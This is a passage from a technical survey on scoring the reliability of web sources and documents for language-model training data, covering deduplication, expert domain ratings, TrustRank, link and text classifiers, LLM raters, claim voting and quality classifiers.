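Some evidence supports keeping older copies of duplicated documents. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) compares two-billion-parameter models trained on data in which the researchers kept different copies. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 60.5 per cent when they favoured older documents, 60.0 per cent when they chose at random and 58.9 per cent when they favoured recent ones. These tests don't measure whether the web address kept with a document belongs to its original publisher, and the earliest copy in a crawl can come from a site that took the text from somebody else.

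Keeping the most trusted copy would work for the heater story, but it would also raise the score of a misleading press release if even one respectable newspaper printed it unchanged. The developer also has to score all the copies before discarding any, so this rule cannot fix a dataset that no longer records the discarded copies' addresses.

Several pipelines keep at least a count of the copies. *LLM360 K2* (2025) notes that different people may repost a well-regarded article on several sites, and stores the number of duplicates so that later users can take it into account. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps several near-copies from each group and counts the domains and crawls in which a text appears. However, a domain count doesn't distinguish newspapers from scrapers.

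It would be safer to keep the addresses of all the copies and choose between them later. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* nearly does this for exact copies, because it marks them in a separate file and the original collection can be recovered. FineWeb removes near-copies only within each crawl, because this produced better models in tests than removing them across all crawls. The same story can therefore remain in the data several times under different addresses, with a score of 0.95 in one crawl and 0.10 in another.

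### Training a model to name its dataset

Good records make it possible to score text before training. They could also help a developer find out afterwards where a model learned something. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. They gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained on two versions of every question and answer. One version was ordinary. The other had a special debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimised

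L = L(ordinary answer) + β · L(answer and tag, after the debug marker),

where L measures the model's prediction error and β sets how much weight the tags get. Users who leave out the marker see a normal answer, whereas a developer who includes it also sees the tag.

The team tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B. They trained both models by example on four datasets (invented author biographies, medical conversations, TruthfulQA, and unsafe questions and answers), then by reinforcement learning on a fifth, about dangerous weapons knowledge. On questions held back from training, Llama identified the right dataset 95.9 per cent of the time and Qwen 95.7 per cent, averaged over the five. Accuracy was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 84.8 per cent for Llama and 90.2 per cent for Qwen.

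These figures don't show that the models can trace how they learned an answer. The five datasets cover very different subjects, so a model could often identify the right one from the topic. A separate classifier with one billion parameters, given only the answers, did slightly better, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent. Mo and colleagues respond with a test in which the models answer with a single letter. DebugLM still identified the datasets well, while the methods that compare answers with the training text failed, almost completely on TruthfulQA. But those methods had only a letter to compare, whereas DebugLM was also given the question and could still identify the dataset from the question's subject.

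The tags still have a practical use. In a further stage of training, the models learned to refuse questions related to a dataset if the developer put its tag in the prompt. They refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others. The tags may also reduce general ability. Llama scored 52.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the training, compared with 58.6 per cent for the original model, and Qwen scored 68.7, compared with 70.1. Some of that loss may come from the extra training rather than the tags.

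A dataset tag is too coarse for web sources. It might identify FineWeb as the origin of a false medical claim, but FineWeb contains pages from both hospitals and sellers of fake cures. Mo and colleagues also tried finer tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors, and report that DebugLM beat the other methods. Each of those authors has a distinct biography, though, while hundreds of news sites report the same events in similar words. A single crawl covers tens of millions of domains, and the team says it is unclear whether the method can handle millions of overlapping sources. They also did not test it on pretraining. Even a model trained with a tag for every domain would repeat the mistakes in the records of where its documents came from. If the developer had kept the scraper's copy of the heater story, the model would credit the story to the scraper.

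Developers can search for individual documents without using tags. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained a program to rank documents by how well they support a model's answer. They tested it on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The right article was among the program's top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, averaged over nine models and five kinds of question, compared with 35.0 per cent for the best existing search method. However, a document can support an answer even if the model learned that answer from another document. All five copies of the heater story support the same answer, so a developer could not use this kind of search to determine whether the model had learned it from the agency or the scraper.

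## Scoring domains with human ratings and the link graph

Once a developer knows which domain each document came from, they can score the domain using expert ratings and links from other websites, both of which are evidence from outside the text. Experts rate a publisher after studying its record. Their ratings measure reliability more directly than links do, but cover only a tiny part of the web. Links cover much more of it and suggest that other websites' owners thought the site worth visiting, but people link to pages for many reasons besides accuracy.

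### What the raters assess

Researchers often use ratings from NewsGuard, a company, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website. NewsGuard scores a site from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the criteria include whether the site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. MBFC rates a publisher's factual reporting in six steps from very high to very low, its overall credibility as high, medium or low, and its political bias.

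A developer has to turn MBFC's words into a number, and the method matters. Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026), in *The Tag is the Signal*, did this for websites linked from messages on Telegram, using the formula

risk = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − f).

Here c is 0, 0.5 or 1 for high, medium or low credibility, and f rises in steps of 0.2 from 0 for very high factual reporting to 1 for very low. A site with medium credibility and high factual reporting has a risk of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, or a trust score of 0.4. Averaging the two ratings would instead give it a trust score of 0.65. A developer who removes every site with a trust score below 0.5 would therefore delete this one under the formula but keep it if the ratings were averaged.

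The three NewsGuard criteria above are standards for journalists. None of them would lower the Gazette's score because its readers insult the mayor.

### How far the raters agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings, which together cover 11,520 domains. Besides NewsGuard and MBFC, they used:

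- Ad Fontes Media, whose analysts rate articles in panels balanced between left, right and centre (283 domains);
- eight professional fact-checkers (60 domains);
- a combination of lists from several media and fact-checking organisations (4,767 domains);
- the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites (1,388 domains).

Lin and colleagues rescaled every set of ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The results ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which they describe as substantial agreement. But the six sets are not all independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC rated as having low credibility, so those two were bound to agree to some extent.

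Raters who put sites in a similar order can still disagree about individual sites, as these scores show.

| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

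MBFC rates Common Dreams, a progressive news site, well above Fox News, while the fact-checkers rate it far below. The two sites' combined scores are almost equal. The fact-checkers also gave lower scores overall, with 80 per cent of their sites below 0.6, compared with 29 per cent for Ad Fontes. This is partly because 40 of the 60 sites they rated were fake or highly partisan. Even so, the table shows that a cut-off of 0.6 would remove different sites depending on whose ratings the developer used.

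Lin and colleagues produced the combined score by first estimating each domain's missing ratings from the ratings it had. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of the variation between domains as possible. This sum captured 68 per cent of the variation.

The estimated ratings deserve some caution. The team tried several ways of filling in missing ratings and kept the version in which the sets of ratings agreed best, so agreement among the completed sets is not further evidence that raters agree. The published score also leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, which are proprietary. At least 1,806 of the 11,520 domains have no rating from the other five sources, apart from their absence from the Iffy list, so their published scores are almost entirely estimates.

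### Merging open lists

NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five of its scores. A developer who wants to publish a list, or let others check it, needs open data. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges two openly licensed lists for this purpose. OpenSources, which Melissa Zimdars compiled in 2016, has 825 domains, and a later version of the Iffy index has 2,040. The merged list has 2,672 domains because 193 appear on both.

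Each category has a value: 0 for fake, 0.1 for conspiracy, 0.2 for unreliable, 0.3 for satire, 0.5 for mixed and 1 for reliable. If the lists disagree about a domain, the lower category is used, so a site classed as mixed by one list and fake by the other starts from 0. This suits a developer who would rather lose some good text than keep bad text. In CRED-1 the choice can affect only the 193 domains on both lists. By contrast, when MBFC's records contained conflicting labels for one domain and neither was more common, Wang and colleagues chose the more favourable label.

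The final score is a weighted sum:

S = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy score + 0.15 × fact-check record + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age + fill × category.

The fact-check term falls as fact-checkers review more claims linked to the domain. If a signal is missing, the last term returns its weight to the category. The published weights add up to only 0.90, so a domain with every signal present cannot score higher.

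Suppose a fake news site is 20 years old and ranks 1,000th in popularity, with no Iffy score and no fact-checks. Its category adds nothing to its score, but it gets 0.05 for age and 0.025 for popularity. The age bonus is small, but it is hard to justify from the data because the median domain on this list of mostly unreliable sites is 14 years old. A cut-off of 0.5 would have a larger effect than this bonus, since half of the list scores between 0.4 and 0.6. These are the mixed sites, which publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading material.

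CRED-1 also includes some information about conduct. OpenSources labels hate sites, and Loth and colleagues placed these in the unreliable category, along with clickbait, junk science and rumour. Filtering by this score would remove some abusive text directly, but the score does not distinguish hate sites from sites that publish bad science in civil language.

### How much of the web has a rating

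*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) maps the links in Common Crawl's monthly archives. Its map for November 2024 contains 50.7 million domains, compared with 33.1 million in the August 2026 crawl, partly because the map includes domains that were linked to but never crawled. The table gives the share of the map's domains that each list would cover if every domain on the list were in the map.

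| Ratings | Domains | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' combined score | 11,520 | 1 in 4,400 |
| NewsGuard, 2022 | 8,178 | 1 in 6,200 |
| MBFC, as obtained by Lin and colleagues in 2022 | 3,216 | 1 in 15,800 |
| CRED-1 | 2,672 | 1 in 19,000 |

The organisations have probably rated more sites since, but even ten times as many would leave more than 99 per cent of domains unrated.

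Counting domains overstates the gap, because raters concentrate on publishers that people read. Wang and colleagues found that, among Telegram messages with a web link, 24 per cent linked to a site with an MBFC rating. Telegram is not a sample of the web, and these figures do not measure how much training text comes from rated sites. A developer could find out by adding up the tokens from each domain. On a general crawl, the rated share would probably still be a minority, since news raters do not review shops, forums, hobby sites and company pages.

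### Spreading trust along links

Search engines had a similar problem more than twenty years ago, when spammers were creating sites faster than people could check them. PageRank, an early way of ranking pages for search, treats links as signs of importance. For a site p,

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum runs over every site q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to, and N is the total number of sites. Each site divides its score equally among the sites it links to. The factor α, usually 0.85, reduces these shares, and every site also gets the same small base score. A computer starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change.

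PageRank has no information about honesty, and a spammer can raise a site's score by creating thousands of pages that link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed the last term:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p).

Here d(p) is zero except for a small set of seed sites that a person has checked and approved. The seeds share a total of 1 equally, so all trust starts with them. The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones, and that a site's trustworthiness becomes less certain with each link away from a seed.

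This example uses four invented sites. A blog links to the Gazette, but no site links to the blog. The Gazette links to the town council's site. The council's site links back to the Gazette and, because a spammer posted on its message board, to a seller of fake cures. The seller's site links to none of the others. The Gazette is the only seed and starts with a score of 1.

In the first round, the Gazette passes its score to the council, the only site it links to, and the council receives 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The Gazette gets 0.15 for being a seed. In the second round, the council splits its 0.85 between two links, so the Gazette and the seller each receive 0.85 × 0.425 = 0.36. The Gazette's total is then 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51, and the council receives 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13 from the Gazette.

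| Site | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 20 | PageRank, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Gazette (seed) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.235 | 0.134 |
| Council | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| Seller of fake cures | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.085 | 0.102 |

TrustRank ranks the Gazette first, whereas PageRank ranks the council first. But TrustRank also gives the seller a higher score than the blog, which may be honest. One careless link was enough to raise the seller's score, and the blog cannot gain trust until somebody links to it. The scores are only useful for ranking sites. A score of 0.235 does not mean the Gazette has a 23.5 per cent chance of being reliable, so a developer could not use 0.5 as a cut-off.

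Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. They inspected 1,250 candidate sites by hand and accepted 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government agency or company. They then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites. For each method, they divided the sites into 20 groups by score. Spam made up almost 20 per cent of the sample in the second-highest PageRank group, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none.

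This result has two limits for a developer of language models. First, the team defined spam as an attempt to mislead search engines, so a low spam rate does not show that the top groups were factually reliable. A sincere conspiracy theorist who never tries to manipulate a search engine is not a spammer. Second, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and such a site has a TrustRank of zero, whatever it publishes, unless someone picks it as a seed. Spammers also learn to attract links from good sites, which is one of several ways to manipulate a trust score.

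### Predicting ratings from links and text

Another approach is to train a program on the rated sites and use it to predict scores for the rest. *Belittling the Source* (Esteves, Chawla and colleagues, 2018) argued for this because new websites appear every day and hand-made lists cannot keep up. It predicted a website's credibility from features such as spelling, readability, contact details and the HTML tags that lay out a page. The tags alone predicted the scores reasonably well. But the training scores came from surveys of web users, who tend to trust sites that look professional, so a program could predict them well by detecting professional design.

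Kondrup and colleagues had far more data and used experts' ratings. They built a graph from Common Crawl's files, with domains as nodes and links between domains as edges. They dropped domains with fewer than three links and collected up to six documents of different lengths from each remaining domain. They released eight monthly graphs and studied the three from October to December 2024, each with at least a billion links.

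The main task was to predict Lin and colleagues' combined score. The team trained on 60 per cent of the 11,520 rated domains, used 20 per cent to adjust the models and tested on the rest. An embedding model turned each domain's documents into a list of numbers, and a small network predicted the score from them. For links, the team used a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates a domain's numbers using those of its neighbours. This network sampled up to 30 neighbours at each step. Its average error was 0.138 when it looked one link away and 0.129 when it looked three links away, so a site's wider neighbourhood contains some information about its reliability.

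The table shows the average error on the December graph, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method in the first row gives every domain the same average score, so it needs no information about individual domains.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same score for every domain | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the domain name | 0.162 |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 |
| Simple link statistics | 0.145 |
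| Graph network, links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Adding text to a links-only model reduces the error by 0.017, while adding links to a text-only model reduces it by 0.007. Text is therefore more informative than links, though each provides some information that the other lacks. The best model's error is 36 per cent lower than the error from giving every domain the same score.

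An average error of 0.107 is still large compared with the differences between many publishers. Raw Story, a progressive site with a combined score of 0.46, and Fox News, with 0.53, are on opposite sides of a 0.5 cut-off, and the model could easily reverse them. Its worst error was 0.515, enough to give a very unreliable site a respectable score. The test domains were also nearly all news sites, while most unrated domains are not, so the result does not show how well the model would score a plumber's website or a recipe blog.

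Kondrup and colleagues also report 85 per cent accuracy in sorting domains into credible and not credible, but this figure mainly measures phishing detection. About 98 per cent of their 662,575 labelled domains came from datasets for detecting phishing, in which a fake site imitates a real one to steal passwords. When they trained a model only on the misinformation labels and tested it on the whole mixture, its accuracy was 47 per cent. Phishing is a different problem from misinformation, and Google's Safe Browsing service, which looks for malware and deceptive sites of this kind, flagged only two of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1.

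Predictions from links also go out of date quickly. A links-only model trained on October's graph was 73 per cent accurate on these labels in October but only 47.5 per cent in November. A model that also used text was 81.4 per cent accurate in October and 81.2 per cent in November. Only 19 per cent of the links in the three monthly graphs appeared in all of them. A developer who relies on links alone would have to retrain the model for every new crawl.

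### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate a domain by name takes little compute, but the table above suggests it is little better than guessing the average. GPT-5-mini also refused to rate 19 per cent of the news domains, and still refused about 6 per cent when it could search the web. Almost all of these refusals were because it lacked information about the domains.

A model can have a large average error and still rank sites sensibly if it uses the scale differently from experts. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises Yang and Menczer's 2025 audit of nine language models, in which the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with those of experts. The models differ from the experts in similar ways, so averaging their ratings would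 not remove the error. They also tended to favour left-leaning sites, and a developer who used their ratings to select training data could pass that preference on to the next model.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tried having the language model judge a site's articles without knowing where they came from. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains, 100 at each of MBFC's three levels of credibility. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, labelled every article for factual accuracy, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It checked accuracy against Google search results. The researchers then gave recent articles more weight:

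weight = 1 / (year of the site's latest article − year of this article + 1).

For example, if a site's latest article is from 2026, an article from that year has a weight of 1 and one from 2016 has a weight of 1/11. If the site has three accurate articles from 2026 and four misleading ones from 2016, weighting raises its accurate share from 43 per cent to 3 / (3 + 4/11), or 89 per cent. A decision tree, which classifies each site through a series of yes-or-no questions, then used such shares to predict MBFC's credibility level.

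The tree was right for 88.4 per cent of domains with time weighting and 83.4 per cent without it. GPT-5.5, given the domain name and up to five articles, was right for 58.9 per cent. Article-level evidence therefore worked better than asking a model about the site. But time weighting favours recent articles, so the score reflects whether to trust a site today. If a newspaper's site has become a casino advertiser, the casino's pages count most, even when the developer wants to score an article from the newspaper's time.

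Many of the 300 sites are well known, so Llama may have recognised their articles and judged them by reputation. The team therefore held back 60 domains whose articles all appeared after the model's release. In three rounds of tests, Llama never correctly named the source of an article from any of these domains. The system still rated 55 of the 60 correctly (91.7 per cent), compared with 55.7 per cent accuracy for GPT-5.5. This is good but small-scale evidence that a site's articles can reveal its credibility without help from its reputation. Only 30 of the 60 domains were new, and the others were established sites with new articles.

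The number of articles per domain strongly affects the system's accuracy. In one round of testing, the system made 11 mistakes, none of them on a domain with eight or more articles. MBFC gives Fox News low credibility, but the dataset held only one of its articles, which was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the site highly. At four labels per article, judging eight articles from each of 50 million domains would take 1.6 billion model answers, plus the web searches. Many small sites also have fewer than eight articles.

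The share of accurate articles contributed most to the tree's predictions, at 57 per cent, followed by the share free of propaganda, at 29 per cent. The team's definition of propaganda includes name-calling, emotionally loaded language and appeals to fear, so this result fits the idea that unreliable sites also tend to manipulate their readers. The evidence is weak, however, because MBFC may consider propaganda when it sets the ratings that the tree learned to predict. The study also did not measure flattery or abuse in comments. The site's link-based rank contributed less than half a per cent, but the researchers recorded it only as one of four grades, which may have been too coarse to be useful.

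### What to do with unrated domains

The simplest way to handle unrated domains is to give them all the same default score. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 0.5 in one of their baselines to show that nothing was known about a site. In a filter with a cut-off, the default can matter more than all the ratings together. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the default is 0.4, the developer keeps only rated publishers and loses almost every small website, including most forums and specialist pages. A default of 0.6 would let in every unrated site, including new scam sites.

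Treating a site's absence from a list of bad sites as proof of quality is a mistake. Lin and colleagues turned the Iffy index into scores by giving 0 to the sites on it and 1 to all others. The site What Does It Mean, which the fact-checkers scored 0 and MBFC scored 0.11, was not on the list, so it received a 1. Loth and colleagues tell users of CRED-1 to treat unlisted domains as unknown.

A predicted score makes finer distinctions, but at web scale even a good classifier would remove many reliable sites. If 5 per cent of a million unrated domains are unreliable, and a classifier is right 85 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 42,500 unreliable domains and wrongly flag 142,500 reliable ones. About three in four of the sites it removed would be reliable. Removing only the sites with the lowest predicted scores would spare more reliable sites but miss more unreliable ones.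 A classifier also reproduces any bias in the ratings it was trained on, and spreads it to sites that no rater has seen.

The third choice is to abstain, using trust scores only where there is enough evidence and handling the remaining text another way. A developer who labels documents can label the remaining documents as unrated. One who filters documents still has to keep or remove each one, and could decide by judging the text itself. Wang and colleagues did this for Telegram messages, most of which contain no link to look up. Abstaining avoids inventing scores for unknown publishers, but if most of the training text comes from unrated sites, the ratings will have little effect on what the model learns.

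## Scoring the text itself: accurate claims and good writing

Expert ratings and links reveal little about a small website that no rater has read and few other sites link to, and there are many such sites. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl and counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

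A developer can still score such sites from their text. One way is to check the factual claims on each page, which measures reliability directly but works only for claims simple enough for a program to check. Another is to use a quality classifier, as many developers now do. This works for any text, but a high score does not mean the page is true.

### Checking claims by vote

Researchers at Google tried checking claims across a large part of the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, define a source's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct. They had no full list of accurate sources or of true facts, so they estimated both together. A source is probably accurate if its facts are true, and a fact is probably true if accurate sources state it. By default, every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. The procedure then has five steps:

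1. Extract claims. Programs called extractors turn sentences into claims with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
2. Estimate whether each page really makes the claim, or whether an extractor misread the page.
3. Where sources disagree, estimate which value is true.
4. Re-estimate each source's accuracy from the probabilities of its claims.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new estimates, and repeat until they settle.

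Without step 2, the extractors' mistakes, which are far more common than mistakes on the pages, would count against accurate sites. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extractors of varying quality read the eight pages and together report each answer 12 times, so a simple count ends in a tie.

The method breaks the tie by weighting the extractors. Each extractor adds ln(R/Q) to a claim's total when it reports the claim and ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)) when it doesn't, where R is the probability that it finds a claim that is on the page and Q is the probability that it reports a claim that isn't. On one of the Kenyan pages, one poor extractor reports "USA", which adds 0.4, and the other four don't, which adds −9.8. The total of −9.4 corresponds to a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that this claim is on the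 page.

In step 3 the sources vote on the true value. A source with accuracy A states the true value with probability A. If there are n possible false values and its errors are spread evenly among them, it states any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. The weight of its vote is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

weight = ln(nA / (1 − A)).

The weights of all the sources that give the same value are added together, and

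P(value is true) = e^(votes for the value) / Σ e^(votes for each possible value).

The sum covers all n + 1 possible values. A value that no source gives has zero votes, so it adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum.

Suppose three websites give the year a bridge opened, and n is 10. Two sites with an accuracy of 0.8 give 1931, and one with an accuracy of 0.95 gives 1932. Each of the two less accurate sites has a vote of ln 40 = 3.69, and the more accurate one has a vote of ln 190 = 5.25. The other nine years get no votes. The probability of 1931 is therefore 1,600 / (1,600 + 190 + 9), or 0.89. If one of the two sites copied the other, they should count only once, and 1932 becomes the more likely year.

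| | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1932 | Probability of 1931 | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sites | 7.38 | 5.25 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| One site copied the other | 3.69 | 5.25 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Dong and colleagues did not solve this problem. Methods for detecting copying existed, but nobody had made them work for billions of sources. A developer who has already removed near-copies would avoid some of the double counting, but a reworded article would still count as a separate vote.

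In step 4, a source's new accuracy is the average probability that its claims are true, with less weight for claims that the page may not make. Suppose the site that said 1932 makes nine other claims, each with a probability of 0.97. Its new accuracy is (9 × 0.97 + 0.11) / 10 = 0.88, and the weight of its vote falls from 5.25 to 4.33, even if the bridge did open in 1932.

Popular misconceptions are a more serious problem, because they break the assumption that errors are spread evenly. If three sites with an accuracy of 0.8 repeat a myth and two equally accurate sites correct it, the formula gives the myth a probability of 0.98. The team tried a version that allows some false values to be more common than others, but it did worse in the full method because they had not found a way to combine it with another improvement.

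When the team set the starting accuracies using outside information from Freebase, a collaborative database of facts, instead of the default values, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But they also used Freebase to judge which claims were true, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

### What fact-checking can and cannot score

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion claims, which 16 extraction systems had collected from more than two billion pages. They scored only pages and websites with at least five correctly extracted claims, which left 119 million pages (about 6 per cent of those in the data) and 5.6 million websites (about 22 per cent). They still scored nearly 500 times as many sites as the 11,520 domains with expert ratings in Lin and colleagues' combined set.

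The researchers then checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand, taking ten claims from each. A site passed if at least nine of its claims were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine were relevant to its subject, and enough were not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, and none of the other 15 failed because of false claims. Twelve failed because their claims were trivial; for example, a site about Hindi films might mostly say that the films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found many accurate sites that a developer relying on links would have ranked low.

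The check covered only high-scoring sites, so it does not show how often the method gives an accurate site a low score. The evidence about low scores is thinner. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Forums often scored low too, including one where a user had written that the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand.

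A claim counts only if it fits one of Freebase's predefined predicates, such as nationality or date of birth. A seller of fake cures could score well by giving correct dates and places for famous doctors, if the extractors had no predicate for what a herb cures. Opinions, advice, jokes, fiction, insults and compliments mostly contain nothing to check, so this score, too, would not reflect the abuse in the Gazette's comments. The low scores for forums are the closest evidence here of a link with conduct, but they reflect factual errors, and Dong and colleagues did not look at how forum users treated one another.

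A language model can rate a whole passage without extracting separate claims. *TRACE* describes a small IBM model trained on articles labelled with reliability scores. The training and test articles came from different sources, so the model could not do well by remembering publishers. The model's instructions mention factual accuracy, logical consistency and whether the text shows its evidence. But a model given only the text may still learn to recognise the style of reliable publishers, which unreliable ones can copy.

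### What quality classifiers learn to recognise

A developer builds a quality classifier by collecting examples of good and ordinary text, or by asking a large language model to rate some pages, and then training a small program to reproduce those labels or ratings. The examples, or the instructions given to the language model, therefore determine what the score means.

OpenAI built an early quality classifier for GPT-3, which Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt from its published description. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Their ordinary examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier counts words and short phrases and scores a page by the probability that it belongs with the good examples. Many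 of the most common authors in the book collection wrote romance or mystery novels, so factual accuracy was not a trait the good examples shared.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the classifier used to build the DCLM datasets. Its examples of good text were questions and answers. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, and the rest from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each Reddit question with its most upvoted answer, and used ordinary web pages for contrast. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the classifier therefore scores how closely a page resembles this kind of text, rather than an encyclopedia or a book. Upvotes show that readers liked an explanation, but most people who ask for a simple explanation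 can't check whether it is correct.

*GneissWeb* (2025) relies even more on machine-written text. Of the 200,000 good examples for one of its classifiers, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by a language model.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a small model trained on Llama 3's ratings of web pages for educational value. Filtering with the classifier reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the smaller set did much better on tests of academic knowledge, which is why such filters became popular.

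Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller set of criteria in *DataMan*. They showed GPT-4 texts that a language model had predicted unusually well or badly, asked it why, and turned its answers into 13 criteria and an overall score. The criteria include coherence, creativity, originality and professionalism. They also include "accuracy", which the instructions define as having few errors of grammar, reference and spelling, not of fact. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents on a scale from 1 to 5, and a small model trained on these ratings matched GPT-4's ratings nearly 80 per cent of the time.

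Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a tool that labels pages instead of grading them. It gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They trained a small classifier on labels produced by Llama 3.1. Wettig and colleagues state that the labels do not capture factual errors.

A developer can score a source by averaging any of these scores across its documents. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) instead uses the median for each host, with ten current classifiers, including those for DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and GneissWeb. Six measure quality, four measure topic, and none measures truth. The paper defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a stand-in for results on standard tests.

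### Usefulness depends on the test

The scores from these classifiers partly reflect a page's topic and format. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on different selections from the same web text and averaged their accuracy on nine tests. A random selection gave 51.6 per cent, and the pages with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores gave 54.2. The researchers then copied only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, and picked pages at random within them. This gave 53.8 per cent, which is 84 per cent of the improvement. For the DCLM classifier, the same procedure recovered only 35 per cent of the improvement, so its choice of pages within each topic and format mattered more.

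The best mix also depends on the test. For MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, it contained much more science and academic writing. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it had more tutorials and pages on hobbies and fashion. FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0 per cent on HellaSwag, lower than the 57.5 per cent for a random selection.

Leaked test questions may account for some of the gains. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found that quality filters tend to give very high scores to web pages that contain questions from the standard tests. A filter could then improve a model's test results partly by adding the answers to the model's training data.

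### Whether good writing comes from reliable sources

A quality score could still track reliability by accident, if accurate publishers also write better. Gururangan and colleagues tested this for their copy of the GPT-3 filter. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution, and a statistical test found no significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.085). This does not prove that the distributions are identical. But with so many articles, the test would have detected a gap of just over two percentage points between them, so any real difference is too small to help a developer.

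We should expect this from a classifier that counts words and phrases. Its good examples included articles from reputable newspapers, and an unreliable outlet that writes like a newspaper uses much the same vocabulary.

Subject and style made far more difference. The researchers collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers and looked closely at 10,000 opinion pieces. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

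Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, scores were one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Still, filtering by this score would tend to remove the writing of poorer and rural students, without any evidence that it was less accurate.

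The filter's scores matched other human standards of quality no better. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended far more on the essay question than on the mark. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

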